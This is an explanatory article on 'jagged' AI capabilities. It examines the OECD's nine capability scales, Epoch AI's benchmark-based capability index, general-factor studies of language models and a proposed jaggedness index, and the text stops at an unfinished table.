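# Jagged AI capabilities and the risk of summing up an AI system in one level

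## Capability levels and the meaning of "jagged"

A capability level is a grade given to an AI system, or to AI as a whole, on an ordered scale. A public body, research group or company draws up the scale and describes each level in words. These grades exist because ministers, regulators and school boards have to make decisions about AI, and few of them can do much with raw test results. The usual complaint about the grades is that AI is "jagged", meaning that it is very good at some things and poor at others, in a pattern that does not match people's experience of other people.

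The AI systems of 2026 prove hard theorems but still sometimes fail at tasks that most people find easy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has passed human experts on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, while people remain measurably better at staying reliable over long jobs, at real novelty and at calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right). *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in the literary magazine The Yale Review, contrasts two results. AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. But when researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic problems, every language model they tested (the kind of system behind chatbots) did substantially worse. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but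 five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. The models tested were not the medal winners, and newer models have since replaced them, so the example illustrates uneven ability but doesn't measure how well today's AI performs.

A grade, such as level 3 out of 5, is useful because it lets the reader infer from tested tasks how well untested tasks will go. This inference mostly holds for people, since skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. For example, examiners don't check whether a pupil who can do olympiad geometry can also count fruit. The dispute over AI grades is largely about whether the inference holds for machines. Some researchers think it holds well enough for one number to be a fair summary. Others would publish only separate scores. A third group accepts a single grade but thinks assessors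 calculate it by the wrong rule.

### Benchmarks, levels and profiles

Researchers measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. GSM-8K, for example, consists of more than eight thousand word problems at elementary-school level, and FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. A score on either means little to an outsider without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. The group must be stated because a system can beat the average adult and still lose badly to a specialist, so whether it is "better than humans" depends on who took the test.

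An assessor who holds many benchmark scores can publish them as a capability profile, a set of separate scores, one for each ability or field. Or the assessor can merge them. If the result is one continuous number, it is a capability index (the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, is one). If the result is a step on an ordered scale, it is a capability level. Merging requires an aggregation rule, such as taking the average or taking the minimum, and the choice of rule can matter more than the scores do. Imagine a system that earns 5 for mathematics, 4 for language and 1 for reading diagrams. Its peak, the level on its strongest ability, is 5. Its floor, the level on its weakest ability, is 1. Its average is a little over 3. All of these are correct, and an official who receives only one of them cannot work out the others. (People also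 use "floor" for a system's level on easy tasks that it should never fail, whatever the ability.)

The individual scores being merged also have problems. A system may have seen the test questions, or close variants of them, during training. The Yale Review essay cites GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Most benchmarks also measure only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, and not reliability, how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or changed slightly. The kiwi problem tests reliability by changing the wording of a problem while keeping the arithmetic the same.

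### Where the word "jagged" comes from

Researchers noticed this unevenness before it was called "jagged". In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy to people because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels hard because it evolved recently, though it may not be hard in itself. If he was right, how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

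Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in September 2023, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The paper reports a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, with 758 consultants, about 7% of those at their grade. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training in how to instruct it.

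About half of the consultants (385) got 18 linked tasks in inventing and launching a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had tested this work beforehand and found GPT-4 to be good at it. In the final version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher. The 2023 working paper put the gain in quality at more than 40%, and that older figure still circulates.

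The other 373 consultants got a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to decide which of a fictional company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the training. The two AI groups combined were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than the group without AI. (The published version's abstract gives this as "19%", but the relative fall is closer to 23%.) Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong.

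The experiment cannot show how common tasks outside the frontier are. It included only one, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 failed at it. The model is also more than three years old. In addition, the study measured people working with AI, not AI alone, and part of the loss came from consultants who relied on the tool when they could have ignored it. The definition has lasted, however. The frontier is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a knowledgeable person fall on different sides of it, and the person cannot tell beforehand which side a given task is on. This was true even for the consultants, who were specialists doing familiar work.

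Jaggedness, in this sense, is unevenness relative to the usual pattern of human abilities. A chart of human abilities would look just as jagged if its tasks were ordered by how hard they are for a pocket calculator. A system's jaggedness therefore depends on which human baseline is chosen, so two researchers can disagree about how jagged a system is even if they agree on every test score.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, popularised the idea on 25 July 2024 in a post headed *Jagged Intelligence*. He was struck that the best language models could solve complex mathematics problems but also claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, make senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, or count two r's in "barrier", which has three. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 consulting study, replied by pointing to it, and a message to a linguists' mailing list, *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*,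 says the paper probably inspired the phrase. The term has since spread to economists and officials. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users cannot find out where it is weak. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, applies "jagged" to AI performance in general, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations.

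### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They consist of nine five-level scales, one for each broad human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and at level 5 an AI system can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. The experts used good benchmarks where they existed, but there were hardly any for social interaction and creativity, so those ratings rest mostly on judgement.

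The table lists the nine ratings and the kind of system each is based on. The last column gives the level, if any, that the OECD assigns to language models alone in its commentary.

| Ability | OECD rating | Systems behind the rating | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems (planners, model checkers) | 1 |
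| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | 2 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and related generative AI | 3 |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | none given |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | none given |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | none given |

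The OECD warns that its ratings, which are all 2s and 3s, are not evidence that AI is fairly even across capabilities. The experts who wrote each scale put the steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and the steps still to come at the top, so current AI lands in the lower middle almost by construction. A 3 for vision and a 3 for language therefore do not represent equal levels of capability. The OECD's methodology chapter also concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

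To reach a level, a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the ability as that level describes it. The experts put language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models lacked well-formed analytical reasoning, made up facts, and could not keep learning while in use, but they had most of the other aspects of level 3, so the experts rated them level 3. The methods chapter instead says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some. If the experts had required every aspect of level 3, they would have rated language models level 2, and an official who sees only the number cannot tell which rule they used.

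The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024. The most advanced language model that the experts considered was a preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. In February 2026 it was gathering comments through its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which still described the indicators as a beta version and named keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. As of June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed no new edition of the ratings. The published ratings were by then based on systems more than eighteen months old, and the field changes quickly.

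### Where the merging happens

Nine separate ratings form a profile that is much more informative than one overall grade, but each rating still summarizes several things.

A single level can hide large differences even within one ability. The social interaction scale has seven dimensions, including embodiment, social memory and social perception. GPT-4o and AIBO are both at level 2, but the OECD explains that they are there for nearly opposite reasons. GPT-4o has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and some perception, but is much weaker at solving social problems. Someone choosing a companion for a care home would not treat them as interchangeable. The mismatch is even greater in problem solving. Language models can take on problems put in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but they were nearer level 1 in the kinds of problem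 they could handle, so any single level would misdescribe one of the two.

Merging across systems is harder to notice, because a row of ratings doesn't show which system earned each one. The OECD rates the best system of any type on each scale. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that language models led on language. The top system on creativity was AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself and found strategies that surprised human experts. On problem solving, older symbolic programs, which follow explicit logical rules, rated a full level above language models. The nine ratings therefore don't describe any single system. Neither AlphaZero nor a logistics planner, for example, can hold a conversation. The combined ratings also look more even than those for language models alone, because they range from 2 to 3,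 while language models range from 1 to 3 and have no rating on three of the scales.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the official wants to know. A labour ministry asking which jobs AI might affect can reasonably look at the best system of each type, since an employer can buy a chatbot for the office and a robotic arm for the warehouse. But a regulator asking whether a particular chatbot is fit to advise patients learns little from AlphaZero's creativity. A brand name can also group different systems together, so anyone grading "ChatGPT" would have to specify which version they mean. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than people expect, one from the GPT-4o era whose knowledge stops in April 2024.

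The remaining step is merging across abilities, which turns a profile into one number. The 2025 report gives no overall grade, but it suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence, a standard that judges AI by its weakest ability. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the nine abilities with what each occupation requires and combines the differences into an "AI Capability Gap index", where a low value means AI is close to what the job needs. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the lowest total, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

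A ranking like that helps a ministry decide where to look first. But if we assume for simplicity that the index adds up the gaps, a job where AI falls one level short on six abilities would score the same as one where it falls three levels short on two. Modest progress on all the scales might close the gaps in the first job. In the second, AI could improve on the other seven of the nine scales without the worker noticing any change. The exposure paper reports differences of this kind, with some occupations most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

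## The case for one number: models that do well on one test do well on most

Adding up a system's gaps hides little if the gaps tend to grow and shrink together, so that a system strong at language is nearly always strong at mathematics and coding too. One number can then represent the whole profile, much as an average grade does for most pupils. People who favour a single index think AI benchmarks show this pattern, and a lot of data supports this view.

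Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (A method note on the same page gives 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures.) So a model's rank on a coding test is almost as good a guide to its rank in mathematics as to its rank on another coding test. Some pairs had only five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

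### How Epoch AI builds its index

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. GPT-2, from 2019, would score zero on FrontierMath, and so would its much weaker predecessor. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, some within months, so none of them can show a long trend. Averaging scores across benchmarks doesn't work either, because models are tested on different benchmarks, and a model tested only on hard ones would look worse than it is.

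Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the way round this that Epoch AI now uses in the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible combinations. They assumed that each model has one capability number, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, for how sharply its scores climb as capability passes its difficulty. The expected score is then:

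score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The curve flattens near 0% far below that point and near 100% far above it.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of about 85% for GPT-4o and 93% for GPT-5. A hypothetical harder benchmark might have a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4. GPT-4o is 0.43 below that difficulty, and multiplying by the slope gives −1.72, which the curve converts to 15%. GPT-5 is 0.45 above it, which gives 86%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 8 points on WinoGrande and 71 points on the harder benchmark.

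The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score, which makes it possible to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose one model has taken only WinoGrande and scored 90%, while another has taken only the imaginary benchmark and scored 50%. Both scores imply a capability of 2.2, so the two models rank equally. A single score for each model would be weak evidence, and Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

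A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Because only the difference between C and D matters, adding 1 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

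For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These numbers are arbitrary, and the index has no maximum. Epoch AI warns that a score is useful only for comparing models.

### How much the one number predicts

The fitted formula gives a predicted score for every model on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared these predictions with the real scores. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. This is a generous test, because the formula was fitted to those same scores.

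A harder test of the index is whether it predicts a measurement it doesn't include. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from the index's capability score. On the remaining models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, more than the index, but on only about ten models.

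The index also tracks progress over a longer period than a single benchmark can. From 2023 to late 2025, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To check whether this rate depended on the choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of them. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year.

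They also looked for signs that companies train their models for the tests they advertise. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with ten on which they hadn't. Models did 0.12 units better on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This is somewhat reassuring, though a check with only 19 benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect. Epoch AI also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

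The index is attractive to officials because it takes almost no work to compute from existing test results, and it puts a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they share no tests.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability to explain this. Researchers who study language models have borrowed two statistical methods that grew out of his work.

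Principal component analysis treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per test and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. This direction, the first component, corresponds to a weighted sum of the test scores, and the analysis gives the share of the total variation that lies along it. The second component covers as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis assumes that each score combines a few hidden factors common to many tests with something specific to that test, and it divides up only the variation that the tests share. In either method, a large first dimension on which every test counts positively is a general factor.

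The first component's share of the variance mostly reflects the average correlation between tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1) × r)/k. With twelve tests, that is 81% if they correlate at 0.79 and 8% if they are unrelated. Four unrelated tests give 25% because there are fewer of them, so shares from small and large sets of tests aren't directly comparable.

The best-known early study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), which covered 591 models. They found a strong general factor but preferred to call it general achievement, because they saw little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a larger general factor in a much smaller sample. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation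 of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model, so their results are not fully independent. Epoch AI analyzed the data behind its own index in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first dimension |
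|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

Each of Zhu's 96 configurations is one model at one reasoning setting, and they are the only ones out of 421 with scores on all twelve tests. A standard check, which compares the components with those in random data of the same size, supported a single factor in both Zhu's data and that of Haznitrama and colleagues. According to Krakauer, the first component typically covers 40% to 60% of the variation in people, so language models appear at first glance to be more uniform than people.

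### Newer models are better at everything

Comparing models with people in this way overstates how closely the models' abilities are linked. If children aged six to sixteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and throwing, their scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three, and the general factor would mostly reflect age. Studies of human intelligence avoid this problem by comparing people of similar ages, but studies of language models usually combine models released over several years, during which developers improved almost everything.

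Epoch AI makes this point about its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from a version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and nearly any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The link between the index and time horizons is also strong partly because both have risen year after year.

Zhu tried to measure the effect of release date by predicting each model's score on each benchmark from its date alone, then repeating the factor analysis on what was left over. He extracted three factors so that he could compare the first factor's share of the common variation before and after, although the standard check supported only one factor. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points was just under the 15 he had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect, but the uncertainty is large (95% interval −5.3 to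 32.7). When he kept only one configuration per model, which left 89, the drop was 24.1 points.

Release date probably explains a fair part of the general factor, but how much is unclear. After the adjustment, the standard check on the 96 configurations still found a single factor. Some of what the adjustment removes is real improvement, because later models are better. The adjusted figure matters most to someone choosing between models released within a few months of each other, because the general rise over the years doesn't help them choose.

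Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores of an older set of open models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. That still leaves a good deal of correlation that size doesn't explain.

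Krakauer compared models only with others from the same period. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after that. He interprets this decline as the general factor breaking up once developers began to specialise in reasoning.

The last figure can't support that interpretation, because it comes from four models. Four models with random scores on four tests would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that there are too few models to confirm a second factor. By then, models were also scoring near the maximum on some of the tests, so the remaining differences between them were mostly noise. The 92% figure comes from only eight models.

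### Whether several numbers predict better than one

A general factor can be large and still leave out something useful. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, once using their plain average and once using three factors. He focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, including GDPval (which compares models on professional tasks) and a test of banking procedures.

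The plain average predicted the hidden scores well, accounting for 77% of their variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it held for the other eight benchmarks. But both figures come from linear methods, which predict a score as a weighted sum. When Zhu switched to tree methods, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, the three factors did worse than the average on all four work benchmarks.

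The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate and 96 cases is very few for them. But an advantage that depends on the choice of method is a weak argument against a single index. It is also unclear how well either approach would predict a wholly new kind of work, because the other three work benchmarks were always among the eleven. Zhu says that one index captures most of what separates models, but advises leaderboards to publish the separate scores as well.

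### The choice of tests decides what "general" means

Epoch AI's first component is the smallest in the table above, at about half. Its analysis differed from the others in several ways, such as estimating missing scores, but its wider range of tests is probably part of the reason. It included video, computer use and games, whereas Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had taken it. Text-only tests tend to make AI look more uniform than it is.

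After the general component, Epoch AI found a second one that was borderline by the usual statistical check. It gave positive weight to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weight to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". It seems to reflect a decision by Anthropic to focus on coding and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

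Ho and colleagues found signs of the same thing in the index's errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore raise Claude's score, and adding photograph tests would lower it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also change the index, because the same questions would then count roughly twice as much.

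Haznitrama and colleagues conclude from their 75% factor that standard benchmarks are largely redundant. They adapted three tests from neuropsychology, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks. But one of the three, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models at most, this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with a general factor that covers only the kinds of test developers already use.

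In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor, which stayed much the same whichever questions they sampled. But they rejected the idea that it was the only factor, and preferred a structure that also had a separate factor for each benchmark. Some of those separate abilities may conflict. Training models to follow instructions was associated with much better results on the instruction-following test and, less consistently, with worse results on a test of loose, story-based reasoning.

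Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models on the general factor alone, after adjusting for who had submitted and tuned them. The order was broadly similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. A single number is thus fairly safe for sorting models into strong, middling and weak, but much less safe for identifying the best one, which is usually what people want to know.

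The people who build the index don't dispute most of this. Ho and colleagues write that their assumption of a single capability number is "of course not the case", and that they chose it because it is simple and turned out to work well. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very good in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. If a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, a reader can see that it is stronger in mathematics than its general score suggests.

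### Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that the distances between them come from the S-curve, which the researchers assumed rather than discovered.

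In the essay's example, one model scores 88% on a benchmark and another scores 27%. With a slope of 1, the S-curve puts the first model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second 1 unit below it. Going from 50% to 88% therefore counts as twice the improvement of going from 27% to 50%. With a straight line, it would count as only about 1.7 times the improvement. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data just as well as the S-curve, so we can't tell from the data which distances are right.

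The essay concedes that this makes little difference to the broad picture, since models' index values correlate at about 0.97 with their simple ranks. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (about 1.0 units) is much larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 0.6), though many users had felt the opposite. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that their sparse data on older models is misleading. The essay's explanation is that the step sizes were never reliable.

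The more serious problem is that the tests change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The essay points out that researchers also began to publish many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning in 2024, which suited the reasoning models that arrived later that year. The slopes of the newer benchmarks are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. If the new tests measured what the new models were best at, the index would have risen faster even if general ability had not. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the slopes could also have become steeper while progress really did accelerate.

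## The case for a profile: AI is uneven when compared with people

The models that score highest on one test can also score highest on another without being equally good at both. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on one test and 10, 20 and 30 on another. The scores are perfectly correlated. But if average adults score 30 on the first test and 95 on the second, the weakest model scores twice as high as people on the first, and the strongest model scores less than a third as high as they do on the second.

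Correlation doesn't show this because the calculation subtracts each test's average and divides by its spread, which removes all information about how high the scores were. If all three models gained 65 points on the second test, the best of them would match people, and the correlation would still be perfect. The one-dimensional index has the same limitation, since it would fit these scores well by treating the second test as harder. The problem would appear only if someone added people to the data. Average adults would rank below every model on one test and above every model on the other, and a single capability number can't represent both rankings.

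AI is uneven in a similar way on real tests. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. On a test of simple visual physics, three volunteers got nearly everything right, but many models have done far worse.

The ADeLe Team, who grade AI systems on 18 separate scales, point out that factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how models differ. If every model of a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability never shows up as a factor. Yet an ability that every model lacks may be what an official needs to know about. The team go too far when they call it inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that models are jagged. The three models in the example differ from each other along a single dimension, and all three are very jagged compared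 with people. So the general factor can be real without justifying a single grade.

### A jaggedness profile and index

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure the unevenness directly.

An assessor starts by choosing which abilities to compare. Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, make a manageable list of ten to twenty, but nobody has shown that a high score for reasoning means a system will do useful work well. Practical skills, such as coding and writing, mean more to users, but the lists are much longer, with 232 work activities in the US occupational database O\*NET and about 14,000 skills in its European counterpart. An assessor could also use the tasks people use AI for. Morris and colleagues think this might suit policymakers best, although the list would keep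 changing with the economy and always lag behind the technology.

For each test, the assessor then works out how far the model is from the human average, in units of the spread among people:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. Any result above a limit C counts as C, and any result below −C counts as −C. Morris and colleagues use a limit of 3 as their example. Without one, a task that no person can do would produce an infinite score. The set of z-scores is the jaggedness profile, and the jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

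J = √( (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² )

N is the number of tests and z̄ is the average z-score. A model gets 0 if it is equally far above people on every test, or equally far below them on every test.

The paper's example uses only two tests. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions. People average 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 13.20, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02.

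| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tests, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. By this measure the newer model is both better and smoother, mainly because it improved so much at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to later research.

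The caution is sensible because the two human baselines don't match. The people who take the AIME are strong young mathematicians, whom the paper describes as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the jaggedness index hides

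The index reduces a profile to one number, which loses much of the information that makes a profile useful. Suppose one system has z-scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2 on four tests, and another has 1, 1, 1 and −1. The first is ordinary on three tests and outstanding on one, while the second is good on three and poor on one. Both have an index of 0.87 and an average of 0.5, so publishing the average as well wouldn't distinguish them. A security agency worried about a dangerous skill would want to know about the first system's peak, and a hospital would want to know about the second system's weakness.

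The result also depends on which tests an assessor includes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were given eight more mathematics tests and scored 1.99 on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. It would then look as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro, although the model had not changed.

Limiting the scores to between −3 and 3 causes a different problem, because it can hide growing unevenness. Suppose a system is 3.5 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and average at visual puzzles, and its successor is 10 above in mathematics and 1 above at the puzzles. The real gap has grown from 3.5 to 9, but both mathematics scores count as 3, so the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the successor appears smoother. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human landmark, such as the best person in a thousand. This would make the limit easier to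 explain, but growth beyond it would still not affect the index. The limit can also hide differences at the bottom of the scale. On a task that nearly everyone gets right, people's scores vary so little that a model with a 10% failure rate and one with an 80% failure rate could both count as −3.

Tests also have ceilings. A perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is only 1.57 above it. A model that never made a mistake on either would have an index of 0.47, even though it was not uneven on these tests at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics but 2.59 at the puzzles, so any successor that came close to full marks on both was bound to look less uneven.

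None of this is an argument against using a profile, since a profile shows all of these differences except those beyond the limit or the ceiling. But a profile needs a list of abilities, and researchers disagree about where the list should come from.

### Letting the data choose: an index with four axes

One approach is to base the profile on test results. In the summer of 2026, a group of researchers rebuilt the Epoch index to give each model four capability numbers instead of one. They also added nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Including people partly answers the ADeLe Team's complaint, because an ability that every model lacks will now show up as a difference between models and people.

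Each benchmark in this version has four weights, which set how much each of the four abilities counts towards its score. The program multiplies a test-taker's abilities by these weights, adds up the results, and predicts a score from the total, much as the original index does from its single number. The S-curve now starts from the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The program also estimates a range of plausible values for each ability, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

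The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most. The table's last column gives the position at the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical tests | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
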